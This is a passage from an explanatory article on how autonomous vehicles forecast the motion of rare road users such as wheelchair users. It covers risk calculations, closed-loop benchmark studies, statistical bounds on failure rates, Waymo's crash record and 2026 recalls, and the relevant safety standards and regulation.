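The steps are not independent, so $s$ has to be the failure rate of the other safeguards in cases where the forecast was already wrong. If the detector misses the wheelchair, for example, both the forecast and the emergency braking may fail. If $s$ is therefore 50%, the vehicle injures someone every 6.7 million miles. A safeguard with its own sensors keeps $s$ lower. The Volvo's standard braking might have done this in Tempe if Uber had left it on.

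The value of $a$ depends mostly on where people are. A wrong forecast for someone who stays on the pavement usually changes nothing. Speed strongly affects $h$, since a vehicle at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. The formula leaves out crashes that unnecessary braking can cause.

$R$ can be small just because the type of road user is rare. In the example, the wheelchair user's risk is 3 in 10,000 per encounter. If the vehicle makes bad forecasts for only 2% of pedestrians and everything else is equal, a pedestrian's risk is a tenth of that. A developer who ranks problems by injuries per mile could leave the wheelchair user's risk at ten times the pedestrian's for years.

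### How forecast error relates to driving

Most forecasting benchmarks are open-loop, meaning the predictor runs on recorded data and its forecasts don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a simulated vehicle acts on the forecasts, so one error can lead to another.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of test by running eight predictors with two planners in a simulator and scoring the driving on safety, speed and comfort together. The driving score correlated strongly with prediction error measured while the simulated vehicle was driving, but not significantly with error on a fixed dataset. The results differ because each predictor changes how the vehicle drives, and the people around it respond. For example, if a predictor makes the vehicle creep forward at a crossing, it then has to forecast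 how pedestrians will move in response.

Calculation time also affected the scores. When the simulator ran in real time, a constant-velocity forecast that took 1 millisecond scored 0.753, and the neural predictor HiVT, which took 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616. With 30 times as long to plan, the scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested predictors with two planners on 50 difficult scenes from nuPlan, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. One planner used only the most likely forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared plans for different forecasts and delayed choosing between them. The table shows selected results. The "mini" predictors are smaller versions, and the final row shows a predictor that extends current motion using simple rules.

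| Predictor | minFDE on nuPlan (m) | Collisions, simple planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 12% | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.23 | 14% | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 1.43 | 12% | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 1.43 | 16% | 2% | 0.850 |
| Autobot-Mini | 2.49 | 14% | 4% | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | 4.32 | 18% | 4% | 0.748 |

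With 50 scenes, 2% is a single collision, so the differences between predictors could easily be chance. The difference between planners is much clearer. Across all eight predictors, the simple planner collided in 55 of 400 runs and the contingency planner in 19. Even with perfect forecasts, the simple planner had six collisions in 50 scenes. Some of these probably occurred because the other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react to the simulated vehicle.

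Forecast errors for unseen types may still be harmful. The learned predictors were all fairly accurate, so the study mainly shows that small differences among them matter little. With the contingency planner, driving did not get much worse until the average error in simulation reached about 1.3 m, and the simple motion rules had the worst driving score. An unseen type could easily cause larger errors than that. Averages over a whole dataset also understate the error in difficult scenes, where it matters most. MTR's minFDE was 1.43 m on nuPlan as a whole but 2.20 m in the 50 difficult scenes.

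Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found a similar gap for systems that plan the vehicle's own path. Among seven systems, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path did not correlate significantly with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score). Among eight systems, a combined measure of collisions, staying on the road and progress correlated with the driving score at 0.90. However, the collision part alone correlated at only 0.45, and the closed-loop test deducted points for driving too slowly, so a metric can predict the driving score well without being a good measure of safety.

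Waymo's results look more favourable to open-loop metrics. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell steadily as the company used more computing power for training. This is consistent with the other studies because Waymo compared different sizes of one design, whereas the others compared different designs, which can have the same average error but make very different mistakes.

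None of these studies separated out unfamiliar types of road user. A held-out-type test could include a closed-loop part, in which a simulated vehicle drives through scenes with recorded wheelchair users and the tester counts how often it comes too close to them.

### How many encounters a rare type needs

Suppose a vehicle meets $n$ wheelchair users and handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

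$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

The distance this requires depends on how often the vehicle meets that type of road user. Nobody has published that rate for most rare types, so the encounter rates in the table are assumptions. The last column applies the formula to the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

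| Assumed encounter rate | Miles needed for 3,000 encounters | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| once per 1,000 miles | 3 million | 1 in 90,000 |
| once per 10,000 miles | 30 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| once per 100,000 miles | 300 million | 1 in 900 |
| once per million miles | 3 billion | 1 in 90 |

Waymo had driven just over 220 million of those miles by the end of March, according to Quartz (2026), so its fleet was covering about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 30 million miles take about eight weeks, 300 million a year and a half, and 3 billion almost 15 years.

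The software will change many times in 15 years, but every recorded encounter will stay useful for testing forecasts. A developer can run each new version on the old recordings and compare its forecasts with what the road users did. However, the recordings can't directly show how people would have reacted to a vehicle that drove differently.

Repeated encounters with the same people provide less evidence than encounters with different people. Suppose the 3,000 encounters involve only 100 wheelchair users, each met 30 times on the same streets. If the correlation between outcomes for the same person is 0.2, a standard correction divides the sample size by $1+29\times0.2=6.8$. The sample is then equivalent to about 440 independent encounters, which raises the upper bound to roughly 1 in 150.

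Counting the encounters is also difficult if the perception system recorded the wheelchair users as pedestrians.

### What the fleet data show

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of any company discussed here. It compares its crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
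|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Injury crashes with motorcycles | 43 | 8 |

These differences are too large to be chance, and they show that Waymo's vehicles are much safer than average human drivers in the places where they operate. Some details of the comparison are open to argument, such as the increase Waymo applies to the human injury figures because people don't report every crash to the police, but no plausible correction would remove a gap this large. The figures for serious injuries don't include that increase.

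The comparison excludes freeways and covers five urban areas with hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz also point out that the vehicles use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The vehicles have not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

A good overall rate can hide a problem with a rare type of road user. If five of the 183 injury crashes had involved one such type, preventing all five would raise the reduction in injury crashes only from 82.1% to 82.6%. Waymo's public categories separate pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, but not wheelchair users, e-scooter riders or people on horseback.

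Waymo's record sets some limit on the harm. If Waymo counts wheelchair users as pedestrians and its vehicles meet one every 10,000 miles, they have met about 27,000 and injured at most seven, the total for all pedestrians. The 95% upper bound for an observed count of seven is about 13, so the injury rate is probably below 1 in 2,000 encounters. The invented values at the start of this section imply eight injuries over the same distance, more than that total, so they are probably too pessimistic for this fleet.

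For a horse and rider met once per million miles, the limit is far weaker. Even with no injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 1 in 90 encounters. There is also no rate for human drivers to compare it with, because crash databases don't record how often drivers pass a horse safely.

Low injury figures don't show that a vehicle's forecasts were good. The vehicle may have forecast a wheelchair user's path badly and avoided contact because it was driving slowly, the person stopped, or their paths never crossed. That may be good enough for safety, but if the forecasts are poor, avoiding injuries depends on other safeguards, which may work less well at higher speeds or on busier streets.

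### The Waymo recalls of 2026

In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, which happened in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later three vehicles drove into lanes coned off for construction (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

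The second recall concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle obeyed an officer's signals and then briefly lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

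Neither recall is evidence of a failure to forecast the motion of an unseen type. Cones don't move, and a police officer walks like any other pedestrian. In the second case, the system apparently had difficulty determining which instruction still applied after the officer disappeared from view. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a related incident in which a Waymo vehicle tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. A predictor could have forecast the police car's path perfectly without representing what the weaving meant.

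The recalls show that a fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still repeatedly mishandle uncommon situations, and that a first repair may not work. The closed-lane problem had already led to a mid-year recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why vehicles drove into freeway construction zones at speed. The software either gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving and, according to NHTSA, planned to update the software to detect and avoid such zones, but vehicles were entering closed lanes again by October.

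School buses are closer to the subject, because they look like other buses but have a special rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which Waymo vehicles stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after Waymo had installed its remedy, and that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed. As far as the filing shows, this too is a problem with following a rule rather than predicting motion, since a stationary bus is easy to forecast.

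### Unknown hazards in standards and regulation

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has broken, such as when a predictor works as designed but forecasts a horse's motion badly. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not set one numerical risk limit for every system.

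UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't specify a kind of predictor, so a developer could use class labels, a grid or both. The developer would have to explain why that choice is safe for the road users the vehicle might meet, and keep checking that explanation once vehicles are on the road.

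Neither standard can turn an unknown type into a known one, but a developer can estimate how many remain. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the probability that the next encounter will involve a type not seen before:

$$P(\text{new type})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

The share of future encounters that will involve a new type of road user is estimated as $n_1/N$, where $N$ is the number of encounters so far and $n_1$ is the number of types met exactly once. If a fleet has examined 10,000 encounters with unusual road users and found 20 types only once each, about 0.2% of the next such encounters should involve a new type. The estimate works only if people or software can tell the types apart, and it applies to the streets where the fleet already drives. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

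UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. With unfamiliar road users, the difficulty is deciding what counts as foreseeable. A wheelchair in the road is foreseeable even if no dataset contains one, since wheelchairs are common. An escaped zoo animal may not be, but it is foreseeable that a large moving object of some kind will be in the road. A developer therefore has a weak excuse for ignoring an object just because it is not on a list of classes.

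In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles and oversees safety recalls. California can also restrict a company's driverless operations, as it did with its freeway ban. Regulators use these powers mainly after a problem has appeared on the road. Crash reports leave out bad forecasts that didn't lead to a collision, which are probably far more common and would give earlier warning.

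Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release by testing each version against internal criteria and setting out the argument in a safety case. It doesn't use its crash comparison for this decision. Waymo's public crash data don't include forecast errors for rare types of road user, so outsiders can't check this part of the argument.

Companies disclose little about how their current predictors handle different types of road users. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* describes a family of models that forecast many road users at once and that Waymo adapted to drive a simulated vehicle, but a research model isn't necessarily the one Waymo's fleet uses. The most specific accounts of how commercial predictors handled particular types came out after crashes, in the Uber investigation and in recall filings. A useful disclosure would briefly state whether the predictor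 receives a class label, what it does with an unidentified object, and how its error on a few rare types compares with that of a straight-line forecast.

### Three views on what should come first

The table of encounter rates gives the first reason to favor class-agnostic prediction. No fleet will soon collect enough evidence to show that forecasts are safe for a type of road user met once per million miles, and any list of types will omit some. A predictor that relies on observed motion at least has relevant information about every object the sensors can follow. It also avoids letting a wrong label outweigh clear evidence of movement.

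No published test has shown how much better a class-agnostic predictor is on types absent from its training. Removing labels may also make predictions less accurate for familiar road users. If this increased Waymo's injury crashes by 5%, roughly the loss of accuracy in some of the experiments on familiar types, there would be about nine more than the 183 recorded over 271.3 million miles. That estimate is probably too high, because many crashes have little to do with forecasts. Of the 183, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, in which another driver may have hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. If only the 24 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles were affected, the increase would be about one. To be worthwhile as a replacement, class-agnostic prediction would have to prevent more injuries among unfamiliar types than it added elsewhere. Using it alongside a class-conditioned predictor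 avoids most of the added crashes but brings the false alarms discussed in the previous section.

Supporters of scale expect larger fleets and end-to-end models to solve the problem. An end-to-end model learns to go from sensor data to a driving plan in one network, so it doesn't have to assign every object to a class from a fixed list. Waymo argues that its fleet now meets many difficult situations regularly, and its low crash rates are strong evidence that this experience has helped. Waymo also reports that more computing power reduces failures in a predictable way. A fleet five times as large would also cut the time needed for the rarest case in the table from 15 years to three.

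But the scaling results concern the total number of failures, most of which presumably involve ordinary traffic. That total could keep falling while failures involving wheelchair users stayed the same. The gains from more data may also shrink. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model trained to imitate recorded driving improved little after about 20,000 scenes. It was a research model run in a simulator, and it was much smaller than a commercial system, so the result doesn't show where Waymo's gains would level off. The recalls are a more direct reason for doubt, since hundreds of millions of miles of driving did not prevent repeated errors at closed lanes and school buses. An end-to-end model may also be harder to check, because it doesn't have to produce a separate forecast that testers can compare with the road user's actual path.

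The third view is that cautious driving matters more than better forecasts. Bouzidi and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. When the simple planner used MTR's forecasts, replacing them with perfect ones did not reduce its collisions, while changing to the contingency planner cut them from 12% to 8%. With perfect forecasts, the same change cut collisions from 12% to 2%. Caution works even when the vehicle doesn't know what an object is, and a developer can add it now. It also seems to slow the vehicle only modestly, as the contingency planner's average speed was about 6% to 16% lower in these tests.

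A contingency planner still has no plan for a wheelchair turning into the road if none of its forecasts includes that turn. It can leave more room around every unfamiliar object, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that one of the most careful systems in their comparison lost points in closed-loop driving because it was too slow. Mild caution can also be insufficient. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which Waymo vehicles on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

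The three approaches act on different parts of the risk formula. Better forecasts lower $q$, and cautious driving lowers $a$, $s$ and $h$. A larger fleet gives developers more encounters with wheelchair users from which to measure and reduce $q$, though it doesn't change how often any one vehicle meets them. Of the three, cautious driving has the best evidence for reducing collisions in the short term, but it can't fully replace forecasting, because the vehicle has to start braking before the wheelchair is in its path.
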